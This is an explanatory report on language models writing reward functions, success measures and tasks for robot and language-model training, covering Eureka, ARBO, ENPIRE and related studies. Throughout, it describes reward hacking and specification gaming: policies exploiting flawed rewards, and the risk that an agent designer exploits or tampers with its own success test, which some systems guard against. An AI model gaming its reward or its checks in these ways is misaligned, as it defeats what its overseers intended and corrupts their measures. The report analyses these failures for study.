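# What robot reward-design loops show about letting AI write the objectives for training AI

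## Designing objectives for learning machines, and handing the job to AI

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Engineers use it to train robots to walk and handle objects, and AI companies use it to train language models to write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. In both cases, someone has to decide what earns a reward. This job is called reward design, and human specialists used to do it. Since 2023, researchers have been giving it to language models, mostly for simulated robots and sometimes for real ones. AI developers now also let models write some of the material used to train other models.

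### One robot task

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Twenty times a second, the arm's controller receives measurements (joint angles, joint speeds, the positions of the bricks) and outputs nine velocities, one for each joint of the arm and fingers. The rule that turns measurements into velocities is called the policy. Here it is a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers. One attempt lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and its record is called a rollout. The reward function is code that takes the situation at each step and returns a number. The learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected total reward over a rollout, usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones.

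The obvious reward is 1 when the first brick sits on the second and 0 otherwise. It matches what the designers want, but the arm learned nothing from it on the full task. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it almost never reaches, grips, lifts and aligns a brick within 7.5 seconds. Nearly every rollout scores zero, so the algorithm can't tell a near miss from flailing. Specialists call such a reward sparse.

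The usual remedy is shaping, which means adding rewards for partial progress. Popov and colleagues tried rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm off the table, and 1 for the finished stack. The arm learned to grasp slowly when only the lifting reward was added, and much sooner when the reaching reward was added too, but it still did not learn to stack. It learned to stack only after the team added reward terms that increased smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the held brick neared its destination. By the end of the study they had stacking policies that succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

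They also found a way to avoid shaping by changing the environment instead of the reward. When training rollouts began at random points along the path of an already competent controller, the arm learned the task from the 1-or-0 reward alone, with a tenth of the experience.

Shaping also caused problems. One version of the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Another earned the reward for lifting by flipping the brick upside down, because the code measured height at the wrong point on the brick. Behaviour like this, which scores well on a reward or a success measure but misses what people wanted, is an exploit, also called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the flipped brick one of the best-known cases in a collection of about 60.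 The paper's account suggests that the arm was rewarded for height itself, but a reply in the discussion beneath it on the forum LessWrong corrects this, explaining that the arm earned a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face passed 3 cm.

### The reward design problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalized the task of designing rewards, and papers on AI-written rewards still use versions of that formalization. The version now common has four parts.

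- M, the world model, holds the situations that can arise, the actions open to the learner, and the rule for how one situation leads to the next. For the Lego task this is the physics simulator.
- A space of candidate reward functions, each written R. If R is a computer program, the space is every program that takes a situation and an action and returns a number.
- A, the learning algorithm, takes a reward function and returns the policy that results from training on it in M. That policy is A(R).
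- F, the success measure, takes a finished policy and returns a score. Papers call it the fitness function, the task metric or the oracle.

The aim is to find the reward whose trained policy scores best:

R* = argmax F(A(R)), over all R in the space

The learner trains on R at every step and never receives F. The designer can measure F, but must train a policy to the end and test it each time. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, applied the definition to language models, which are given a sentence describing the task and must write reward code R that makes F(A(R)) as high as possible. Later papers treat F differently. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on training agents for a racing game, assumes that the designer cannot consult F at all during the search. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), F may come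 from a human operator or an automatic procedure.

The best reward can differ from F itself. Singh and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. F rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise F directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the plainest copy of F, with a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. Few people would have arrived at those numbers by thinking about the task. A good reward helps the agent learn, so its merit depends on the agent as much as on the goal.

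The same experiment illustrates Goodhart pressure, the tendency of strong selection on an imperfect measure to favour the measure's errors. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers steer by them. Suppose a designer had judged the 3,240 rewards by how long each kept the agent free of thirst, which seems sensible because an agent has to drink before it can eat. The reward that was best by F fell only in the middle of the range on thirst-free time. The designer would have picked the top scorer, which made water so attractive that the agent's fitness suffered. Better learning algorithms add to the pressure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a poorer one would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer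 meant.

Errors in R and F therefore have different consequences. The arm that flipped its brick scored well on R, but it would have scored zero on a test of whether one brick sat on the other, and a designer who checked would have thrown that reward out. If F itself is wrong, the formal problem offers no way to detect the error, because it defines the best reward as the one with the highest F. So automating the reward that helps a learner reach a goal is a different task from automating the measure of whether it got there.

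### How people design rewards

Reward designers guess at a reward function, train an agent on it, look at the result and guess again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities who had each designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. To judge the result, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted some measure of performance.

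Ma and colleagues quote the 92% and also say that 89% of respondents in the same survey called their rewards sub-optimal. Papers on automated reward design rely on such figures, but Booth and colleagues, who ran the survey, do not report the 89%. They asked whether people had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and let them tick several answers. Of the 35 ticks, 31 (89%) were for some form of yes, which is probably where the figure comes from. The other four were for no, so at most 20 of the 24 respondents (83%) had seen such behaviour. Some of them blamed the learning algorithm and changed that. Seven respondents had caught an agent using a loophole in the reward.

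Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same paper, in which Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour with the food-and-water task. An agent could learn this version from the success signal alone, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. More than half (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that for some placement of food and water the best policy under it did worse than the true optimum. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the states in a reasonable order, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever, because each step there earns 0.3 and walking to the food risks thirst, which earns −1 a step. Most participants (83%) also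 set rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds rewards up over time.

The experiment covered one toy task and one hour, so its percentages should not be applied to professional robotics. Another result in the paper probably applies more widely. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed only the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. A reward that works with one learner can fail with another, and intuition about the task is little help in predicting which learners it will work with.

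All of this makes reward design appealing to automate. The work is a cycle of writing candidate rewards, training on each, scoring the results and revising. A language model that can write code can run this reward-design loop, and can repeat it more times than a person would be willing to.

### Five things a designer can hand over

In this report, the designer model is the AI that writes the objective, and the trainee is whatever trains on its output. "Letting AI write the objective" can mean any of five things, listed here in order of how much of the job they move from humans to AI.

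1. The reward terms and their weights. People fix the task, the simulator and F, and the designer model writes R, down to details such as the 0.125 for reaching the brick. Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, works at this level.
2. The success measure. The designer model also decides what counts as stacked: how well aligned the bricks must be, say, and for how long they must stay put.
3. The task and the environment. The designer model chooses the bricks, the starting positions, the physics and the range of problems the trainee meets.
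4. The rubric. For work with no single correct form, such as a legal memo, the designer model writes the list of criteria by which another model grades the result.
5. The choice of goal itself. The designer model decides that stacking bricks is worth learning, or what the next AI system should be good at.

A developer doesn't have to follow this list in order, and might automate the environment while keeping a human-written test. The biggest change between the first item and the second is in how independent the check is. As long as a person supplies F, a designer model that has misunderstood the task will write rewards that score badly, and the loop will discard them. Once one model writes both the reward and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the flawed reward will score well.

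### Why AI developers want this for language models

In language-model training, an environment is software in which the model can act, such as a code repository, a copy of a shopping site, or a spreadsheet. Each task comes with a verifier, a program or another model that determines whether the attempt earns reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describe a cycle in which the model attempts the task, the verifier scores the attempt, and the scores are used to update the model. The score serves as both the reward and the measure of whether the objective was met, so R and F are often the same piece of code. Whoever writes that code takes on the first two items on the list.

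This material is expensive and hard to make well. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The Lego problem also recurs here. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, so buyers want tasks that it solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and said the main bottleneck was keeping quality up while producing more. One interviewee worried about ensuring that human contractors were "not just using LLMs".

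*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 companies had sprung up to sell environments by January 2026. It found that people still wrote most rubrics, though some firms were trying to have models do it. The case for automation rests on flexibility as well as money. *EnvHarness* (2026), from a team led by Google Cloud AI Research, criticizes hand-coded environments as rigid. They behave the same way whatever the trainee is bad at, and the trainee has nothing left to learn from them once it has solved their tasks. A designer model could in principle keep writing new environments aimed at the trainee's current weaknesses.

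The laboratories aim to go further down the list. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems because this speeds up its work, and that the trend, taken far enough, leads to a system able to design and develop its own successor. Anthropic adds that this is not inevitable and has not happened yet, which is consistent with recent measurements. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks, including building better evaluators. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score.

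Researchers have been letting AI write objectives for robots, with reward code that anyone can read and trained behaviour that anyone can watch. Much of that work has gone well. But most of it concerns only the first item on the list, and it uses simulators that people built and success measures that people chose. The plans for language models also include the tests, the tasks and perhaps eventually the goals. What does success with robots tell us about those plans?

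## How a language model writes and improves a robot's reward

We start with Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, because later papers still use it as a baseline. Its designer model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models. The tasks, simulators, learning algorithm and F came from existing benchmarks.

### One run, step by step

In one of Eureka's tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to one target orientation after another. F is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row. A run goes as follows.

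1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that defines what can be measured, such as the object's rotation and the positions of the fingertips. It leaves out any existing reward code. GPT-4 receives this code, a one-sentence description of the task, and some general tips on writing rewards. One tip is to return each part of the reward separately as well as the total.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, independently of one another. Some of them crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
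3. Each working program trains its own policy from scratch, and F scores the result.
4. The loop picks the reward with the highest score and turns its training record into text. This summary lists the value of F and of each part of the reward at about ten points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning reward, the summary and some advice on reading it, and writes 16 new programs. If success stayed near zero, the advice is to rewrite everything. If one part of the reward barely changed, the learner could not improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one part is far larger than the rest, GPT-4 should shrink it.

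After five rounds, the loop returns the best reward from any round. GPT-4's prompt in each new round includes only the previous round's best reward and omits the other 15 candidates, even those that failed in informative ways.

Five rounds of 16 candidates make 80 per search. Since a search can get stuck, Ma and colleagues ran five for each task, for a total of 400 candidates per task and 11,600 across their 29 tasks. Training the policies takes nearly all the computation. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 chips, so the five searches for a task needed up to five days on that machine.

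### Two edits

After one round on the hand task, the best reward had a single part:

reward = exp(−20 × rotation error)

This equals 1 when the object is at the target orientation and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The policy trained on it reached 9.29 targets in a row. In the summary, this part of the reward levelled off early while the number of successes kept climbing. GPT-4 judged the rotation part adequate and added a penalty, which it described as a penalty for large angular velocities:

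reward = exp(−20 × rotation error) − penalty

penalty = exp(−10 × (spin speed − 5)) if the spin speed is above 5, and 0 otherwise

The score rose to 10.43, but the penalty does nearly the opposite of GPT-4's description. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, falls to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, and practically disappears for a fast-spinning object. Each score came from a single training run, so the rise may be due to chance. Either way, nothing in the loop would have rejected the faulty penalty, because the score had gone up.

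GPT-4 made better use of the summary on another task, making a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The reward had one part for speed and one for the height of the torso. During training the speed part grew from about 1 to more than 200, while the height part stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both, as a human engineer would have done after looking at the same curves. At a speed of 5, for example, the speed part fell from 148 to 2.7, which put it in the same range as the height part. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energy use. With these changes, the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

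### How good the rewards were

Nine of the 29 tasks involve a variety of robots, including a four-legged walker, a small drone and an arm that opens a drawer. In the other 20, a pair of hands throws, catches, pours, stacks or opens things. Eureka's rewards were compared with expert rewards, written by the researchers who had designed each task. Eureka's matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in the first group and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%. The abstract says that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure includes ties.

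Ma and colleagues also report an average gain of 52%. They put each task on a common scale:

normalised score = (F with Eureka's reward − F with the bare success measure as reward) / |F with the expert's reward − F with the bare success measure as reward|

A score of 1 means as good as the expert, so a gain of 52% corresponds to a mean of 1.52. The mean uses task scores limited to between 0 and 3. The upper limit keeps a few very high scores from dominating, such as the 11.98 for a drawer-opening reward. The lower limit slightly favors Eureka, because a task on which it did worse than the bare success measure counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

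The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The experts supplied one reward per task, while Eureka chose the best of 400, but the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to make the experts' rewards work. After Eureka chose a reward, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on it and averaged the results, so one lucky training run can't explain the gains.

Eureka's first rewards were on average worse than the experts', and it overtook them only in later rounds. Two rounds of 16 attempts worked better than a single round of 32, so revising helped more than just generating extra candidates. When GPT-4 received only F, without the values of the separate reward parts, the normalised score on the nine varied tasks dropped by 28.6% on average, and by more on the robots with many joints. F measures how well a policy did, but it does little to show which part of the reward to change.

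The best-known result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, depended on a two-stage training plan as well as a good reward. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then practised, with the same reward, the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start never completed a turn. People devised this plan, much as Popov and colleagues had chosen better starting positions for their Lego arm.

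### Rewards that don't resemble human ones

To check whether GPT-4 was reproducing rewards from its training data, Ma and colleagues computed the reward that Eureka's function and the expert's would each have given at every step of a policy's training, then measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward scored higher than the expert's. The drawer-opening reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's, and one for the object-turning hand scored 1.45 with a correlation of −0.26.

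The code of these two examples supports a weaker claim than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run against human intuition. The drawer reward has two terms for gripping the handle, worth at most 1 each, and a third equal to exp(20 × drawer opening). When the drawer is open far enough to count as a success, the third term is worth about 2,400. A person could have written this reward, though most would hesitate to make one term so dominant. Because a correlation is sensitive to a few extreme values, such a reward can correlate poorly with another that favours the same behaviour.

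The reward for the hand looks more like a mistake that happened to work. It compares the object's orientation with the target using a number that is 1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The formula gives the same reward for 1 as for 0. It gives the highest reward for −1, which is presumably why the hand learned at all. Rewards like these are new in that GPT-4 did not copy them from the experts, and they scored well, but neither fact is evidence that GPT-4 understood the task.

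### Letting the designer model direct the search

By 2026 researchers were trying to get more out of each trained policy. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) examined an earlier system that kept its candidates in a search tree. Of 684 candidates on seven tasks, 77% neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in any later prompt, though each had taken a full training run.

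Their own system, ARBO, keeps a log of every candidate so far, with its code, its score, the training curve of each reward part, and the error message if the program crashed. The designer model is an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and work with files over many steps. Its folder holds the log and its own notes. In each round, the agent searches the log, decides which results matter, writes a hypothesis for each new candidate, and submits a batch of a size it chooses. A separate program trains and scores the candidates and adds them to the log.

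The agent works out most of its search strategy as it goes. Li and colleagues set one part in advance because they expected an agent left alone to keep refining the reward it currently favoured. Their rule has the agent try structurally different rewards for the first five rounds and then refine the best one. After 20 rounds without improvement, the agent goes back to trying new designs for up to five rounds.

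Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five earlier methods on ten of the two-handed tasks. Every method used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and could test 128 candidates per task.

| Method | Mean success rate on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Bare success signal as the reward, no search | 0.014 |
| R* | 0.640 |
| REvolve | 0.655 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 |
| Eureka | 0.792 |
| ARBO | 0.918 |

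The figure of 0.014 shows how much these tasks need reward shaping. Eureka came second among the methods that search, ahead of four later, more elaborate designs. Almost three-fifths of ARBO's lead over Eureka comes from two tasks: putting an object in a bucket (0.984 against 0.527) and stacking blocks (0.812 against 0.529). The two methods scored similarly on most of the other tasks.

These numbers are less reliable than those in the Eureka paper. They are the best scores seen during the search, all with the same random seed for training, whereas Ma and colleagues retrained with the winning reward before reporting its score. Every method in the table was scored this way, so this probably affects the ranking less than the exact values. Li and colleagues also ran Eureka in batches of 4 candidates instead of 16, so it had many more rounds than in its original form.

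ARBO's advantage was largest where feedback was scarce. When a policy had to keep a simulated power grid running for four weeks, ARBO scored 2.9 times the average of the other methods, most of which never completed a single four-week scenario. On traffic lights, where every step gives information about delays, all the methods finished at nearly the same level. Keeping a full history seems to help most when the score alone gives little information about what went wrong.

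ARBO also depends on a capable language model. When Li and colleagues replaced MiniMax-M2.7 with MiniMax-Text-01, which does not reason at length before answering, the gain almost vanished. On most tasks, MiniMax-Text-01 used up its budget without finding a reward that trained a working policy or beat the reference reward. Eureka depended less on a strong model. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, it still matched or beat the experts on most of the nine varied tasks. Because the tasks and models differ, this is only a hint that directing a search takes more ability than revising one reward when prompted.

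Even with a better search, each candidate on the two-handed tasks took an average of 23 to 134 minutes to train and test, depending on the task. At the overall average of one hour, 128 candidates would take 128 hours if run one after another. ARBO also processes about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) of input per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka.

### Rewards that fail to train

Averages over the best rewards don't show what a typical bad one looks like. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied individual failures, mostly in small grid puzzles rather than on robots. In one puzzle, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the rewards, either in one attempt or with up to three revisions after short trial runs.

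| Puzzle | No added reward | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey, the 58.3% average for first attempts combines rewards that worked with rewards that hardly worked. Wang and colleagues trained five policies on each of five rewards and estimated that the choice of reward explained 96% of the variation in success, while randomness in training explained almost none.

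Two kinds of error kept recurring. The first was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect rewards and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. The second was misunderstanding the software's interface, such as using the wrong number for an action or requesting a measurement that did not exist. These errors disappeared from the finished rewards once the prompt described the software completely.

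On LavaGap and FourRooms, adding the model's rewards gave worse results than using the original reward alone, even after revision. A loop that included the original reward among its candidates would have avoided this, because the original would have scored higher on F.

Automatic feedback can make a reward worse. Wang and colleagues' system warned the designer model of reward hacking whenever the average reward was high and the success rate was low. They also tried it on simulated running and hopping, which have no success rate, and the software recorded the rate as zero. The warning then appeared in every round, and in response the model removed parts of the reward that had been working. With the same total training, the hopping robot scored 882 under the standard reward and 525 under the revised one.

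Revision also helps less when the first prompt is better. In a further test, the first prompt included the revision prompt's list of common errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent Chinese model, then solved DoorKey 99.5% of the time on its first attempt, which left little room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 improved from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor when it could revise. But none of the six comparisons, covering three models and two puzzles, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With ten training runs per comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the results suggest that on simple tasks, prompting a strong model well can achieve much of what revision achieved with a weak one.

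### Rewards that suit one stage of learning

Eureka gives each reward a single score, based on a full training run with that reward. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why this score can be misleading. An unskilled policy may need a large reward for getting near a drawer handle, but once the policy can grip the handle, the same reward may interfere with learning the rest of the task.

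They tested this on the drawer-opening task, with three rewards that suit different stages. Policies trained only on the early reward peaked at an average success score of 0.013, as did policies trained only on a late one. Policies trained from the beginning on the reward closest to the task itself reached 0.215. Policies that switched rewards after a short warm-up on the early one reached 0.389, but a warm-up twice as long led to only 0.233. A loop that scores every reward separately would throw out the early reward, even though it is useful as preparation.

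The results varied so much between training runs that a gap as large as the one between 0.215 and 0.389 would turn up about three times in ten even if the warm-up made no difference. Scores at the end of training were also higher with the warm-up (0.163, against 0.022 without it), but most of the skill had been lost by then. With rewards written by language models, the warm-up raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of rewards but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. On an easy balancing task, every schedule reached the maximum score.

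Wu and colleagues also tested how early in training they could tell which reward is better. They copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the copies. At the earliest point they tested, the copies performed almost equally well, and repeated trials often produced different winners. Later in training, repeated trials could produce a consistent winner, though often only if the copies trained for long enough. Early results from weak policies are therefore a poor guide to which reward to keep.

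### Cheaper tests

This matters because the obvious way to reduce the compute the loop needs is to judge rewards before training has finished. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that has to cross a square 12 metres wide among up to 20 walking people. It tests rewards in three stages, starting with the one that takes the least compute.

The first stage involves no training. The system ranks recorded journeys by a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. It then checks whether a candidate reward ranks them in a similar order, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Eight candidates evolve in this way over ten generations. The second stage has 16 rounds. In each round, the system uses each candidate to train a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. This training totals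 about a million steps, a tenth of one full training run. Only the third stage trains full policies, for ten million steps each, over three rounds.

With the final reward, the robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 89.4% for a reward designed by people and 86.7% for one from Eureka. Most of the gain came by the end of the second stage, when the success rate had reached 92.9%. The search took 9.2 hours of GPU time and cost $4.81. CARD, another automated method, took 36 hours and cost $18.02, and its success rate was 91.4%.

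Wu and colleagues found that early rankings are unreliable, but Zhao and colleagues argue that tests using little compute predict the results of tests using more. Their evidence is that scores have similar distributions at all three stages, which does not show that the same rewards rank highest at each stage. The 92.9% success rate after the second stage is better evidence, but it comes from a task that a policy trained on a simple reward can already do fairly well. On a task like drawer opening, where an untrained policy almost never succeeds, a test after so little training could easily eliminate the best candidate.

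With the new reward, the robot also spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, up from 4.2% with the human-designed reward. The success rate does not include this intrusion. The robot collided with people less often and took slightly shorter paths, so it may have been cutting more closely in front of them. With the rewards from Eureka and CARD, the intrusion figure was also over 7%. EvoNav's designer model received this figure along with the other results, but it still produced a reward that increased both success and intrusion.

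### What cheap iteration buys

In one of Eureka's two-handed tasks, the hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The expert's reward produced a success rate of 11%. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 this reward and its training summary, and the best revision after one step raised the success rate to 91%. They suspect that people know which measurements matter for a task but are less good at turning them into a reward. This fits the trouble that Booth and colleagues' participants had with food and water.

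The loop could discard the kettle reward without anyone finding out what was wrong with it. The same goes for a program that crashes, a term that keeps an agent walking in circles, or a term so large that it outweighs the others. Each of these lowers F, so the loop can reject the reward and try another. This costs a few dollars in the cheapest case and takes several days of computing in a more expensive one. A designer model therefore only needs to be right sometimes, as long as F is higher when it is. But the loop doesn't correct an error that leaves F unchanged, so a term meant to penalize fast spinning can stay in a winning reward even if it barely does so.

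## Who supplies the measure of success

Eureka and ARBO searched for rewards, but people had written the success measure, F, before either search began. Most of Eureka's 29 success measures are a single line of code. For opening a drawer, F is 1 if the drawer's position is past 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For balancing a pole, F is how long the pole stays up.

Eureka uses F both to pick the winning reward and to score the results. Ma and colleagues retrained with each winning reward before reporting a result, but they scored the new policies with the same F, so a policy that exploited F would have scored well both times. The headline numbers show that GPT-4 could write rewards that raise F, but not whether the robot did what people wanted.

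The task of pouring water from a kettle into a bucket is a good example. Small balls stand in for the water, but F doesn't count them. It is 1 when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units (presumably 5 cm) of the bucket. When GPT-4's revision of the expert's reward raised the success rate on this task, that meant only that the spout reached the right place more often. The policies may well have poured too, but a hand holding the kettle upright beside the bucket would have scored the same.

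Other measures in the set have similar gaps. In block stacking, F depends on the positions of the blocks but not on whether the hands have let go or the stack stays up. In a task with two blocks to push, a policy earns half a point if only the left block arrives and nothing if only the right one does. The door tasks are odder. For one of them, GPT-4's instruction was to close an open door, but F is 1 when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means the double door is open. A human engineer would have asked which was intended, whereas the loop keeps the reward with the highest F.

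Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks may have no F. They replaced the automatic training summary with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid was running. Twenty people compared videos of the resulting runner with videos of the one trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the runner developed with the comments, although it was a bit slower and F measured only speed.

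Li and colleagues also took F from existing benchmarks. They added protection against tampering, which ARBO needs more than Eureka did because ARBO's designer model is an agent. The scoring program runs outside the agent's workspace, and the agent can't start it with any of its tools or change recorded scores. The agent therefore can't raise its score by rewriting the test or an old result, but it can read F's definition and could still find a reward that exploits a gap in it.

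### Letting agents write the detector

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so F can be one line of code. On a real robot, someone has to build a way of telling from cameras and sensors whether the task is done. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) handed much of this work to coding agents. The researchers used eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own agent. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T), inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

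In the first stage, the agents build the environment with human help. They write a routine that puts the objects back after each attempt, and they set limits on the robot's movement, so that crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure. They also write the detector, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. People contribute a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and specify the detector's required speed, precision (the share of its reported successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes it catches).

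One detector checks whether a zip tie is fastened. It cuts the strap and the head out of the camera images and tests whether the strap passes through the head. It checks from two angles because a single view can make an unfastened tie look fastened. The agent tried different search prompts and cropping settings, then sped up the code until the detector returned a result within 150 milliseconds. For pins, the agent combined how well the pin lines up with the hole in the image, how deep it has gone, and how much force is measured at the arm.

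The test uses labelled examples that the agent may not train on, and the agent may not change how the score is computed. It may study the detector's mistakes, though, so after many revisions the detector could do better on those few minutes of examples than on new ones. Xiao and colleagues report the detector's speed but not its final precision or recall. The examples also date from before any policy had trained against the detector, so they can't include a trick that a policy discovers later.

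In the second stage, the agents can call the detector and the reset routine but not edit them. Each agent gets a basic training codebase and internet access, and its goal is to succeed in 50 episodes in a row. It reads papers, forms a hypothesis, changes the training code, runs the robot and studies the logs. Agents at different stations share code and copy what works. On pin insertion, the most valuable idea was a term that keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour, which raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points.

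Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 99% on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. A rollout counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If attempts were independent, a policy with a 44% chance of success on each attempt would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The robot's attempts are not independent, since it can react to its last failure, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill. That is reasonable, but the 99% still can't be compared with success rates for single attempts. For tasks that involve delicate contact, the reset routine also places the robot at the start of the hardest phase. In pin insertion, for example, the pin is already hovering over the hole.

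Going from one robot station to eight cut the time to solve Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to reach near-perfect pin insertion from over 90 minutes to about 40. But language-model costs grew faster than the number of robots, and each robot spent more of its time idle while its agent read about the others' work.

Success in simulation did not reliably carry over to the real robot. Xiao and colleagues gave Push-T to three agents: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. At first the agents wrote control programs instead of training neural networks. All three solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Friction and the block's movement vary between trials in ways the simulator leaves out, so a person can write a good F for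 a simulated task and still learn little from it about the real one.

ENPIRE goes further than Eureka because agents wrote the code for F. But people supplied the labels, set the required accuracy, and made the rule that nobody edits the detector once training starts. The agents had to reproduce a human judgment on examples they did not control, which is a much narrower job than deciding what success means.

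### Letting a model write the task too

A designer model that invents tasks can make two new kinds of mistake, inventing an impossible task or writing a wrong test for a task. The available systems differ most in who would notice these mistakes.

In *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote obstacle courses for a four-legged robot. Each course is a program that sets the height of the ground and places eight goal points. The reward function stayed the same throughout. An automatic filter rejected courses that were too high or had too large a drop, but nothing checked that the rest were passable. Eight policies trained in parallel on different sets of courses. Only the policy that did best across all the courses so far went on to the next round, so a policy trained on impassable courses would be eliminated. GPT-4o then wrote variations on the courses that had trained the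 winning policy.

GPT-4o wrote the courses used for selection, but Liang and colleagues designed the 20 used for the final test. They included staircases, stepping stones and balance beams, and never showed these courses to the model. On them, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than one trained on courses designed by people. The score used to pick the winner therefore came from a different source than the score in the results, a separation the Eureka experiments lacked. If GPT-4o had drifted towards easy or strange courses, the final test would have revealed it.

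*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) delegates far more. Given a robot and an object such as a microwave, GPT-4 proposes a task, chooses the other objects, arranges the scene, splits the task into steps and writes rewards for the steps that need reinforcement learning. A second model checks that the objects suit the task. For each step, the system runs the learning algorithm eight times and continues from the end state with the highest reward. It has no separate F to decide which attempt was best.

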